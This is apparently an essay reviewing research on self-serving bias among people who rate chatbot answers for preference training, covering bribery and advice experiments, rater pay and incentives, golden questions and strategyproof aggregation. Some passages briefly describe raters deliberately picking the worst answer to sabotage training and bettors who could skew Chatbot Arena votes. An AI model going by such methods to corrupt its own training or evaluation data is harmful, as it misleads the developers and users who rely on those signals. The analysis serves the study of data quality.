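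Gneezy and colleagues designed the two versions to separate greed from gratitude. A referee who felt she owed something to the more generous author would have favoured that author in both versions, but referees mostly didn't do so when they could keep both bribes. In a further version with no jokes, the referee kept both payments and simply named a winner, and the higher payment won 94 per cent of the time. So these referees were happy to return a favour when there were no jokes to judge, but reluctant to give a dishonest verdict unless they could keep only the winner's bribe.

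The referees' 0-to-10 ratings are the closest evidence of what they believed, because they earned nothing by distorting them. When referees kept both bribes, their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with those of the independent raters. When they kept only the winner's bribe, the correlation fell to 0.15, which is not clearly different from zero. Perhaps the bribe changed how funny the jokes seemed. Or the referees may have chosen the winner for the money and then adjusted their ratings to match. Gneezy and colleagues suggest that some rationalised their choice after the fact.

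Starting with less money than the contestants does not explain why referees took bribes. When Gneezy and colleagues gave referees $20 to start with, the higher bribe still won 88 per cent of the time. Referees who could pick a winner and decline the money declined it in only 10 per cent of cases.

The main comparison is small, with 20 referees in each version and two verdicts from each referee. The authors also chose their own bribes, and 66 per cent of the bribes were zero when the referee would keep both, against 26 per cent when she would keep only the winner's. Fewer referees in the keep-both version therefore received envelopes containing different amounts. When the amounts did differ, the average difference was similar in the two versions, at $2.64 and $3.03.

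An experiment with pineapples avoids this problem, because the bribes were the same for everyone. At a market in Shillong, in northeast India, research assistants asked 120 shoppers to taste pieces of two pineapples and say which was tastier. Four experimenters had tasted the fruit beforehand and agreed on the better one. With no bribes, 77.5 per cent of shoppers chose it. When the seller of the better pineapple offered 10 rupees to anyone who picked his, and the seller of the worse one offered 20, only 35 per cent chose the better one. When shoppers got both bribes, 30 rupees in total, whichever pineapple they picked, the figure rose to 67.5 per cent. The shoppers didn't know they were in an experiment, and the difference between the bribes was 10 rupees, about 17 US cents at the time.

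In both places, then, a benefit biased the verdict only if it depended on the verdict. This is a problem for the simplest explanation of the case of the man and his sister. He reads the flattering answer however he votes, much as the keep-both referee keeps both bribes whatever the verdict. If his vote is biased, he must gain something from the vote itself, such as the satisfaction of ruling in his own favour or a conversation that continues in the tone he prefers.

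### Learning the stake before or after

The joke experiment doesn't show how many referees fooled themselves and how many just took the money. One way to find out, suggested by the lawsuit, is to vary when people learn what they stand to gain. By the time they decide, everyone knows the same facts and has the same money at stake. A merely greedy person will therefore do the same thing in either order, but a person who needs to believe in her choice will find it harder to do so if she formed an honest opinion before learning what she stands to gain.

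In *Bribing the Self*, a 2020 study by Gneezy and colleagues with Marta Serra-Garcia, advisers recommended one of two investments and earned a commission on one of them. According to Gneezy and colleagues' paper on bribery, advisers who learned about the commission before privately evaluating the options were clearly biased towards the investment that paid it. The bias was significantly smaller among those who learned about the commission afterwards.

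Saccardo and Serra-Garcia used a simpler game in which the better advice can be calculated. An adviser recommends product A or product B to a client who knows nothing about either. Each product is an urn with five balls, and the client receives the value of one ball drawn at random. Three of the balls in A are worth $2 and two are worth nothing, so A pays $1.20 on average. B is equally likely to be good, with four $2 balls, or poor, with two. The adviser sees one ball drawn from B.

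If that ball is worth nothing, the chance that B is poor rises from 50 to 75 per cent, because a worthless ball is three times as likely to come from the poor urn. B is then worth 0.75 × $0.80 + 0.25 × $1.60 = $1.00 on average, so the client should take A. If the ball is worth $2, B is worth about $1.33 on average and the client should take B. The adviser also gets a 15-cent commission for recommending one particular product, which creates a conflict of interest when the ball counts against that product.

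All the advisers saw the commission on the screen where they made their recommendation. Half had also seen it before they saw the ball. When there was a conflict, 79 per cent of the advisers who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62 per cent of those who saw the ball first. When there was no conflict, the figures were 89 and 86 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

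So about 17 advisers in 100 gave self-serving advice only because they knew about the commission when they looked at the evidence. Greed alone doesn't explain the other 62. Some of them probably got the odds wrong, and advisers generally leaned towards A, the product with no uncertainty about its quality. Others could have convinced themselves that their advice was right after they learned about the commission. In another test, advisers who saw the ball and the commission on one screen behaved like those who saw the commission first, so looking at the evidence seems to help only if advisers don't yet know what they stand to gain. The man with the quarrel can't look at the evidence that way, because he knew whose side he was on before he started typing.

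There is a duller explanation for the effect of order: people may just pay more attention to whatever they see first. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia accept that they do, and argue that inattention is what makes self-deception possible. In their model, an earlier self sees the evidence and decides what to pass on, and a later self makes the recommendation. The earlier self can suppress bad news, but the later self knows that this sometimes happens. If she remembers no evidence at all, she works out the chance that there was a conflict as

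ϕ × (λp + 1 − λ) / (λpϕ + 1 − λ)

where ϕ is the chance of a conflict before any evidence, λ is the chance that she notices the evidence in the first place, and p is how often she suppresses bad news that she has noticed.

Suppose an adviser's commission conflicts with her client's interest half the time, and she always suppresses evidence of a conflict. If she normally notices 90 per cent of evidence but remembers none, the probability of a conflict is 0.91. Her blank memory is little comfort, because she rarely misses evidence by accident. If she normally notices only half, the probability is 0.67, and it becomes easier to recommend the product that pays the commission. Advisers who see the commission first attend less to the ball that signals quality, which makes it harder for them to tell suppressed evidence from evidence they honestly forgot.

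The advisers' stated beliefs support this model only weakly. In a larger experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisers request an order, which they usually got, and asked them after their recommendations how likely it was that B was poor. On a scale where 1 means a mathematically correct response to the ball and 0 means no response, advisers who got the order they wanted scored 0.38 for balls that suited their commission and 0.31 for balls that didn't. One would expect this pattern from people who dodge bad news, although everyone responded much too little.

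Order had little effect on these beliefs. When a worthless ball counted against the commission, advisers who had asked to see the commission first, and did, scored 0.42, while those who had asked to see the ball first, and did, scored 0.48. These scores correspond to estimates of about 61 and 63 per cent, respectively, for the chance that B was poor, when the correct answer was 75. Across all conflicts, the same two groups differed by 19.5 percentage points in how often they gave self-serving advice. A two-point difference in belief looks far too small to account for that. Advisers may have distorted some other belief, such as whether taking the commission was wrong, and Saccardo and Serra-Garcia point out that they didn't measure such beliefs. The evidence that order changes recommendations is much stronger than the evidence that it does so by changing beliefs about the product.

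### People who ask to see the money first

Part of the 19.5-point gap has nothing to do with order. Advisers who asked to see the commission first were more selfish in a separate task, so they might have given worse advice whatever they saw first. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia could separate this difference from the effect of order because they granted each request with a probability of only 75 per cent. Among advisers who asked to see the commission first, those whose request was granted gave self-serving advice about 10 points more often than those whose request was denied. Among advisers who asked to see the ball first, having the request granted reduced self-serving advice by about 9 points. When their requests were denied, the two groups gave self-serving advice equally often.

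When the choice was free, 55 per cent of online workers asked to see the commission first, as did 45 per cent of people who said they worked in finance or law. When seeing the commission first cost 5 cents, a third of what advisers could earn from it, 41 per cent still chose to do so. When seeing the ball first cost the same amount, 30 per cent chose that. About half of the professionals who asked to see the ball first said they did so to limit bias in their own judgment, but hardly anyone who asked to see the commission first gave that reason.

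Some of the 41 per cent who paid to see the commission first surely had motives other than self-deception. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia cut the commission to one cent, 13 per cent of advisers still gave up 5 cents to see it first. They can't have done so for profit, and curiosity or confusion seems more likely. Still, the fall from 41 to 13 per cent suggests that most of the demand depended on the size of the commission.

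Philosophers have long doubted that people can deliberately deceive themselves, since they would know what they were doing. These advisers came close to it. They chose the order that made self-serving advice easier, and it biased their advice about as much as it biased the advice of people who had no choice. But 30 per cent paid to see the ball first, which made selfish advice harder for them, so some people know about their own bias and will guard against it if they get the chance.

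The effect of order on recommendations did not change significantly when Saccardo and Serra-Garcia multiplied the 15-cent incentive by 10 and by 100.

### When there is a right answer

Jokes and pineapples are matters of taste, which may be what lets people excuse self-serving judgments of them. In one version of the joke experiment, Gneezy and colleagues replaced the jokes with a task that anyone could score. Two contestants named the ink colours of as many words as they could, and the referee could keep only the winner's bribe. She received a sheet for each contestant with one dot per correct answer, so she only had to count the dots to see who had done better.

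The better performer won 83 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the better joke. The higher bribe still won 76 per cent of the time, but that figure overstates the bribe's influence, because the better performers in this version happened to send larger bribes. Once Gneezy and colleagues allowed for that, the size of the bribe mattered much less than it had with jokes, and performance mattered much more than joke quality had. Referees could still have avoided the truth by not counting carefully, but most of them seem to have counted.

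In a larger experiment, referees applied a fixed standard instead of comparing two people. In *An experimental investigation of lobbying and bribes* (2025), Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen put 416 students in pairs, each with a worker and a referee. The worker had five minutes to make English words from the letters "aabbells" and deserved a bonus for scoring at least 200 points. The referee checked the words and decided whether the worker had passed. In some versions, the worker could offer a bribe of up to $5, which the referee could keep only if she awarded the bonus. In some, the two could also chat.

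Referees had reasons to be honest. Each undeserved bonus reduced what other winners received, and there was a 10 per cent chance of an audit, which would cost a dishonest referee $2.50 and the bribe. The expected penalty was too small to deter anyone who cared only about money. A referee who took a typical $3 bribe could expect to lose 0.1 × ($3 + $2.50), or 55 cents.

Without chat, referees gave the bonus to nearly the same share of undeserving workers when bribes were impossible (21.3 per cent) as when they were allowed (21.6 per cent). But bribes changed which workers got it. Across the versions that allowed bribes, 27 of the 66 undeserving workers who paid got the bonus (41 per cent), compared with 3 of the 34 who didn't pay (9 per cent). Workers who paid and workers who didn't had nearly the same scores. When bribes were impossible, referees tended to favour workers who had only just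 missed the threshold. That tendency disappeared when bribes were allowed.

Most of this contrast came from pairs who could chat. Among undeserving workers who chatted, half of those who bribed got the bonus, while none of those who didn't bribe got it. Without chat, the figures were 29 and 13 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Workers also chose whether to bribe, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as how well they pleaded their case.

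At the end, referees reported what they thought their worker's score had been. Among undeserving workers in the versions without chat, about 21 per cent had received the bonus, but only 9 per cent had a referee who reported a score of 200 or more. So at least 12 per cent of these workers' referees gave a bonus to someone who, by the referee's own account, had not earned it. Those referees weren't deceiving themselves about the score, and the fixed threshold left them little room to do so, though some of the permissible words were obscure enough to argue over. With less room for an honest-looking mistake, most referees turned the money down, and 39 of the 66 bribes from undeserving workers failed.

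This experiment differs from the one with jokes in too many ways for the threshold alone to explain the result. The audits and the harm to other winners must have discouraged some referees, and no rival stood to win instead. The dot-counting version is a cleaner test because only the task changed, although it had just 21 referees. Both experiments suggest that a rater with a stake will distort the feedback less when asked whether an answer gets a date right than when asked whether it was fair to his sister.

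Counting the undeserving winners in the word game would not have revealed the effect of the bribes. The same is true of counting winners in a preference dataset, because nearly every comparison produces one winner whether or not the rater was biased, and the only way to find the bias is to check which answer won.

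## What raters stand to gain, and when it counts as bias

A stake is anything a rater gains or loses depending on which answer they choose, such as time, approval, a future model that suits them, or money for a particular verdict. The experimenters gave the referees who judged jokes a stake, but people who rate chatbot answers may not have one. If they don't, the experiments on self-serving judgment would have little to do with them.

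### Time, approval, influence and money

Many paid raters earn a fixed sum per task, so their hourly wage depends on how fast they work. A $50 assignment described in The Nation might take six hours or 16, which works out to $8.33 or about $3.13 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey by the Communications Workers of America, covers 160 people in the United States who train and test AI systems. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and more than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. The union campaigns for these workers, so dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond.

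A rater who rushes usually saves the same time whichever answer wins, much as the referee who kept both bribes got the same money whoever won. Saving time gives the rater a reason to favor one answer only if that answer is quicker to choose. Suppose a user writes that a certain medicine is safe with alcohol and asks how much to take. One answer goes along with this and the other corrects it. A contractor has to look the medicine up before voting for the correction with any confidence, but can accept the agreeable answer at once, and being paid per task makes that a little more tempting. Only paid raters have this incentive, since a visitor to Chatbot Arena may be impatient but loses no wages by reading slowly.

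Approval matters most to people who rate answers about their own lives, such as the man who quarrelled with his sister or a Community Alignment rater who asks about her own marriage. Users tend to like approval, but that doesn't establish how far this shows up in real preference data. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers may also have had this stake, since a worker with a real problem could get more sympathy by voting for the sympathetic reply and continuing the conversation from it.

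Nearly everyone has some interest in what future models will be like. In the union's survey, 52 per cent of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent believed they were training it to replace their own. Someone who believes this has a reason to rate badly. A contractor interviewed in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training, but doubted it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

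The doubt is reasonable, because if a rater would gain $1,000 from some change in a model and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, the vote is worth a tenth of a cent to them on average. Nobody would go to much trouble for that, whether to lie or to be fair, so a rater who enjoys siding with their own group can do so and lose almost nothing.

Outside the laboratory, people bet money on chatbot rankings. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* sets out the rules of a market that paid out according to which company had the highest Chatbot Arena score on 30 June 2026. Trading on AI at Kalshi, another betting market, grew tenfold during 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*. Anyone who both bets and votes has a stake much like the joke referee's. The bets establish a motive for biased voting, but they don't show that anyone has acted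 on it. Doing so would be awkward because Chatbot Arena picks the two models at random, as *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) explains. A bettor would have to wait for the right model to come up and then recognise it by its style, without seeing its name.

Contractors have a more ordinary version of the same stake, because they can lose work by giving verdicts their employer dislikes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI was choosing contractors for InstructGPT, it marked down candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. A candidate who wanted the job therefore had a reason to guess what the researchers would say. This stake pulls verdicts towards whatever the company wants, which may be less flattery.

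### The contractor and the stranger's question

A serious objection is that many raters are contractors with no stake in the answers they compare. The man with the quarrel may gain from answer A, but a contractor who compares two answers to his question won't have to follow the advice in either. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors working for OpenAI. They read real ChatGPT prompts without seeing the user's name, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. OpenAI's internal documents also show the contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

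These contractors resemble the independent students who judged the jokes without knowing about the bribes. When the stake is approval, the objection seems right about most chatbot requests, because a rater's self-respect doesn't depend on something like a stranger's cover letter. If all human feedback came from contractors like these, the premise that raters have a stake would be close to false for the kind of stake that worries people most. How much the objection matters therefore depends on how much feedback comes from users instead.

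The objection is weaker when the contractor has a problem like the stranger's. A contractor who has just stopped speaking to his sister may want answer A to be right, although he has much less to gain from it than the man who asked about his own quarrel. None of the experiments on self-serving judgment tested this kind of resemblance. The objection also doesn't apply to the contractor's interest in finishing quickly or in agreeing with the people who check the work. So the premise clearly holds for users who rate answers about themselves, but only in some cases for contractors.

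### Raters who save effort

A contractor may pick the worse answer without reading it, pick it knowing it is worse, or come to believe it is better because that is convenient to believe. Only the third is self-serving bias. The contractor who told Cox about sabotage alternated between choosing at random and deliberately choosing the worst answer, and neither involved self-deception. Many raters may also have no opinion to distort. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters from their data, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

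Economists study hidden effort with a principal–agent model, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work it can't fully observe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, apply it to an AI company and its raters. They assume that a rater either judges a comparison carefully or flips a coin. If e is the share of comparisons the rater treats carefully, and p is the chance that a careful rater would pick answer A, then

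chance of picking A = e × p + (1 − e) × ½

Suppose 90 in 100 careful raters would pick A. If raters are careful only 60 per cent of the time and flip a coin the rest of the time, A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74 per cent of the votes. The score difference that a reward model fits to those votes falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Coin-flipping therefore weakens the measured preference but can't reverse it. The worse answer can win, however, if most raters make self-serving choices.

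Each rater chooses e by weighing expected pay against the effort of being careful. The company can't see e, so it estimates it from a sample of the work and pays accordingly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple contract that pays everyone a base wage and gives a bonus to those who pass a test. The test consists of golden questions, comparisons with a known answer that are mixed in among the ordinary ones.

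Suppose there are ten golden questions, the pass mark is eight, and careful raters always get them right. Someone who flips a coin on every question has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. A rater who is careful on 70 per cent of items and flips a coin on the rest gets 85 per cent right on average, and passes about 82 per cent of the time. If the company uses 400 questions and keeps the pass mark at 80 per cent, the first rater almost certainly fails, but the second now passes almost every time, so the longer test makes it safer to be careless on some items.

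The company can respond by raising the pass mark, but the rater will adjust again. If the rater's effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially as the company added golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when the rater adjusts, the company's loss from being unable to see effort shrinks only at the rate of 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 100 to 400 questions would therefore cut the loss by a little more than half. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that if the company pays in proportion to average measured quality, the loss shrinks at the rate of 1/n, so the same increase would cut it by three-quarters.

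A good golden question has an answer that hardly anyone would dispute, because a wrong answer to a 50–50 question doesn't show how hard the rater tried. It also has to look like the ordinary questions, or raters will be careful only when they spot one. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find the comparisons it predicts with the most confidence, then having experts check them. In most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model's prediction matched the human choice more than 90 per cent of the time on the tenth of comparisons with the highest confidence.

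They tested golden questions on 90 raters recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Other test items told the rater which option to select. Raters who got every golden question right were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed one, and this gap was wider than the one for the items with instructions. So the golden questions were better at identifying careful raters. Finding out whether the bonus makes raters more careful would require comparing their work with and without it.

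Real shortcuts are also less random than a coin flip. Cox spoke to a contractor who appears to have been fired for using AI to do the job, and another who said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. A chatbot would presumably get most golden questions right, since their answers are meant to be obvious, and the company would then pay a bonus for ratings that reflect the chatbot's preferences.

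Golden questions are a poor test for self-serving bias because people find it hardest to fool themselves when the answer is obvious. A rater who favours his own side in every family quarrel could still get every golden question right. If the reward model learned from raters who usually preferred to hear that they were right, it would assign high confidence to some flattering answers, and a company that used those as golden questions would penalise the raters who disagreed. The expert check might catch this, but only if the experts didn't share the preference.

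Liu, Wang and colleagues instead propose measuring how consistent each rater's judgments are with one another. This makes sense when there is no agreed answer, and it should catch raters who answer at random. But it would miss raters who always favor themselves, because their judgments are consistent too.

### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters may put effort into pushing the model their way. Suppose three raters say how warm a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the company uses the average. They want 2, 3 and 7, so honest answers give 4. If the third rater exaggerates and says 10, the average rises to 5, which is closer to what he wants and further from what the other two want.

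Raters who only choose between answers can exaggerate too. Someone with a mild taste for warmth might honestly pick the warmer answer 60 times in 100. If he picks it every time, the reward model will infer a far stronger preference. Raters can exaggerate this way only if their honest choices would vary. In the limiting case, raters always choose the same way, so they can misreport which answer they prefer but not how strongly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that in this case RLHF approaches a voting rule that gives them no reason to lie.

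A method with that property is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, the rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and gets his way by overstating his preference about a feature that nobody, including him, really cares about. The example is a constructed worst case, so it doesn't show how much harm a typical manipulator would do.

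Preventing manipulation can also lead to worse outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either let one fixed rater decide everything or always choose between the same two options, however bad both are.

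Suppose one rater in ten decides which answer the method picks. He values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method has to pick A, for an average benefit of 0.1, although B would have given an average of almost 1. He has no reason to lie about his preferences, but his honest report leaves each of the other nine with 0 instead of 1.

Avoiding this requires stronger assumptions about the problem. In the example with three raters, a company that used the median instead of the average would get 3 whether the last rater said 7 or 10, so he would gain nothing by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues build on this idea. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and allows for uncertainty by judging each possible model on the least favourable estimate consistent with the data.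 It leaves raters only a small incentive to lie, and approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The guarantee requires that the company can adjust every feature independently, which looks doubtful for a chatbot because franker answers are often less comforting.

In the models of effort and exaggeration, raters know what they are doing. One rater decides how hard to work, and the other knowingly misreports his preference. Neither model describes a rater whose bias leads him to sincerely believe that answer A is better. He works hard, reports what he believes and has nothing to gain from lying, so a strategyproof method would record his bias accurately. Taking the median wouldn't remove the bias either if most raters leaned the same way.

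### When an interest is an error

Calling a rating biased implies that the rater should have set self-interest aside. Whether they should depends on their role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence, or have some authority to decide how a model should behave. Coyne leaves open whether confusion between these roles helps to explain sycophancy. Coyne also doesn't work out what each role implies for self-interest, but the implications are fairly clear.

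Contractors hired to apply the designers' judgment should answer as the designers would. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". Such a contractor makes a mistake by letting a personal interest influence an answer, even if the contractor's view is wiser than the company's, and the designers are free to overrule that answer.

Raters who supply evidence should set their interests aside too, at least when the question is one of fact. When the question is what a community thinks, whether they should depends on how the company asks. A rater estimating whether most people would find a joke offensive should try to ignore her own feelings. But if she is in a representative sample and the company wants to know what each member thinks, her own feelings are the evidence, including any effect self-interest has had on them.

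Authority is different because it depends on who the raters are, not on whether they are right. Coyne compares raters who have it to a "mini-legislature". A lone contractor has no such authority, but a randomly chosen, representative group might, if the company agrees to be guided by it. Its members could reasonably speak up for their own interests, since representation is partly meant to get different people's interests heard. Coyne thinks their discretion should probably still have limits, and people would think poorly of a legislator who voted for whatever paid her best.

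Suppose a user's heating has been broken for a month and he asks a chatbot whether he can stop paying rent. Answer A encourages him to withhold rent until the landlord makes the repair. Answer B tells him to complain in writing and keep paying while he gets legal advice, because he could be evicted for not paying. The rater is herself a tenant with a bad landlord, and she prefers A.

Part of the comparison is about the law where the user lives, and there she is supplying evidence. If her dislike of landlords makes A's legal claims look sounder to her than they are, she is biased in the ordinary sense. Her experience may still be useful. She may know, as a homeowner might not, that landlords ignore polite letters, and Coyne notes that affected people can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. A company that excluded every tenant to avoid bias would lose this knowledge. But she may be unable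 to tell which of her judgments come from experience and which come from grievance.

Whether the chatbot should sound indignant or neutral is largely a matter of style, and Coyne would mostly leave that to the company. Reasonable people disagree about how readily it should encourage tenants to confront landlords when the law allows either course, and no fact settles the question. On this question, a tenant on a panel of raters may be entitled to favour tenants, provided that landlords also have their share of the seats.

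Paid raters are unlikely to form such a panel by chance. People who earn a median of $15 an hour probably include many more tenants than landlords. If a company pooled their ratings, its model could favour tenants even though every rater had answered honestly. The company can't fix this by keeping only the raters who agree with its staff and presenting the result as the public's view. Coyne points out that such filtering removes the independence that would have given the raters any authority.

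Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and giving raters the role that suits each question. The tenant could then say which answer gets the law right without also having to say whose side the chatbot should take. If she only picks the better answer, her vote mixes her knowledge, sympathies and interests, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

The man with the quarrel has a weaker claim than she does. He knows best whether an answer comforted him, and a chatbot that served only him might reasonably give that some weight. But when his vote goes into a preference dataset, it also affects what the model tells other people about their own families. He can at most give evidence about whether he treated his sister fairly, and nobody chose him to represent everyone who has fallen out with a relative.

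## How much freedom rating instructions leave

The man who quarrelled with his sister can vote for the flattering answer in good conscience only if the rating instructions leave room for his own judgment. If a company told raters to pick whichever answer had fewer spelling mistakes, he would have no excuse for picking the other one.

Anthropic gave its raters a lot of freedom. Bai and colleagues "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what helpfulness and harmfulness mean, as quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025). Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data from a crowd would be as good value as a smaller dataset with more checking. OpenAI's form for InstructGPT was more detailed. Contractors judged each answer on 12 points, including toxicity and hallucination (made-up facts), according to *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM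 Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025). Eleven had only two possible answers, but the other was an overall quality score from 1 to 7. To give that score, a contractor has to decide how much a made-up fact matters compared with, say, a rude tone.

Two honest people can disagree under instructions like these. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user with no work experience wants to invent some to get a job as a lawyer, and admits his résumé is bad. One reply asks whether it is bad because he hasn't done the things he claims. The other asks what is wrong with it and offers to help fix it. The rater preferred the first, as would anyone who thinks a harmless chatbot shouldn't help people cheat. But someone else could find the first reply needlessly insulting and see no harm in offering to fix a résumé. When Buyl and colleagues gave the pair to two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose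 the first reply and DeepSeek-V3 chose the second.

The word "helpful" causes the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. A rater who wants support for the man with the quarrel will pick answer A, and one who wants a practical next step will pick answer B, which tells him to call his sister.

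### How often principles settle the choice

Buyl and colleagues call this freedom "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion judges use when legal principles conflict or don't settle a case. But a judge's decision is open to review and correction, while raters make their choices without such review.

One study measured discretion using 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drafted chatbot rules with public input. The principles include being helpful, avoiding harm and not acting as if giving professional advice. For each pair of answers and each principle, GPT-4o picked the answer that followed the principle better, or neither. The principles agree if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other. They conflict if two of them favour different answers. If someone with a headache asks what to do, for example, "take an aspirin" may be more helpful,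 but "see a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts. The principles give no guidance if none of them favours either answer, as when one answer recommends a balanced meal and the other exercise.

Buyl and colleagues applied this method to the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University.

| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
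| Principles agree | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Principles conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Principles are silent | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Rater went against principles that agreed | 28.9% | 14.4% |

The first three rows are shares of all pairs, and the last is a share of the pairs where the principles agreed. Even 21 principles did not settle the choice in about half of the HH-RLHF pairs and three-fifths of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, mostly because none of them favored either response. A rater with a stake in the outcome probably has a better excuse when principles conflict, since he can cite one that supports his choice. When no principle favors either response, he has none to cite, but he also can't be accused of breaking one.

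Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against principles that agree. In HH-RLHF this happened in about 15 of every 100 pairs (28.9 per cent of the 50.7 per cent where the principles agreed). *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that such raters misread or ignored the principles, but the HH-RLHF raters had never seen the list. The principles also count as agreeing when only one of them favours an answer and the other 20 favour neither. For example, if the only principle that applies favours a reply because it sounds slightly less like a human being, a rater who picks the other reply because it is clearer has made an "arbitrary" choice.

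Language models varied widely on the same measure. On HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the agreed answer 9.3 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6 per cent, both less often than people did, but the much smaller Llama-3 8B did so about two-thirds of the time. The two low figures may not mean that people are careless, because the models could decline to choose, and Buyl and colleagues counted only the pairs where a model made a choice. The agreed answers also came from GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 may share some of its biases.

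The figures for open pairs are therefore more useful than those for arbitrary choices, because they estimate how much freedom raters would still have if a company gave them a list of principles. Anthropic's crowdworkers relied on their own intuitions, so they presumably had more freedom.

A longer list of principles might not leave raters with less freedom. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would cover some cases where the current ones give no guidance but create new conflicts, and that cutting the controversial ones would remove some conflicts but leave more cases without guidance. Some of the conflict comes from the list itself, since one of the 21 principles puts the common good above individual rights and the next puts individual liberty above collective welfare.

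When principles conflicted, HH-RLHF raters most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and least often favored being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, though no principle won or lost every time. The raters were therefore doing more than rewarding answers that gave users what they asked for. But they were rating for harm, often after trying to provoke the model themselves, so their ratings are a poor guide to how people rate advice about their own lives. Buyl and colleagues left out the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, where such advice would be more common, because they thought those pairs differed mostly in style and correctness.

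### The answers, the raters or the question

Raters may disagree because some pairs of answers are hard to compare, or because of how the company asks for ratings. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, lists unclear guidelines, finer rating scales, the order of the items and fatigue among the causes.

Dsouza and Kovatchev tried to separate these explanations with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. The students had an hour of training, but the instructions deliberately didn't define "quality". Each student judged the same answers in two tasks, scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5 in one, and choosing one or neither of two answers shown side by side in the other. Two students judged each pair.

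When they saw the answers side by side, the two students made the same choice 59 per cent of the time. They picked opposite answers 19 per cent of the time, and in the remaining cases only one of them had a preference. More surprisingly, a student's choices matched that student's own separate scores only 60 per cent of the time, about as often as the two students' choices matched each other.

Few pairs caused serious disagreement in both tasks. The overlap between the two sets of difficult pairs was 0.25, where 1 would mean the sets were identical. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the answers. If they are right, a company can give raters more or less freedom by redesigning the task, without changing the answers.

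The study's design can't rule out the simpler explanation that students are just erratic, though. Two erratic students would disagree on different pairs from one week to the next, even if the task stayed the same. No student did the same task twice, so nobody knows how much the disputed pairs would have overlapped without a change of format. The study also provides little evidence about which people disagree, because it compared human raters with language models. The models, all fairly small, had trouble with almost entirely different pairs from the ones that divided the students.

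### Raters without an opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues offer a rival explanation for much of the disorder in ratings. They argue that many ratings aren't preferences, because people with no opinion will still answer when asked. In those cases, the rater has no opinion for self-interest to distort.

Ghafouri and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot answers. One rater saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater scored identical answers at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a judgment on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind. One person scored a neutral reply about whether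 Kanye is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers picked the 44 cases because the scores had changed, so we can't tell from the counts how common either problem is.

PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, better shows how common inconsistency is. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and 16.7 per cent of the time a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

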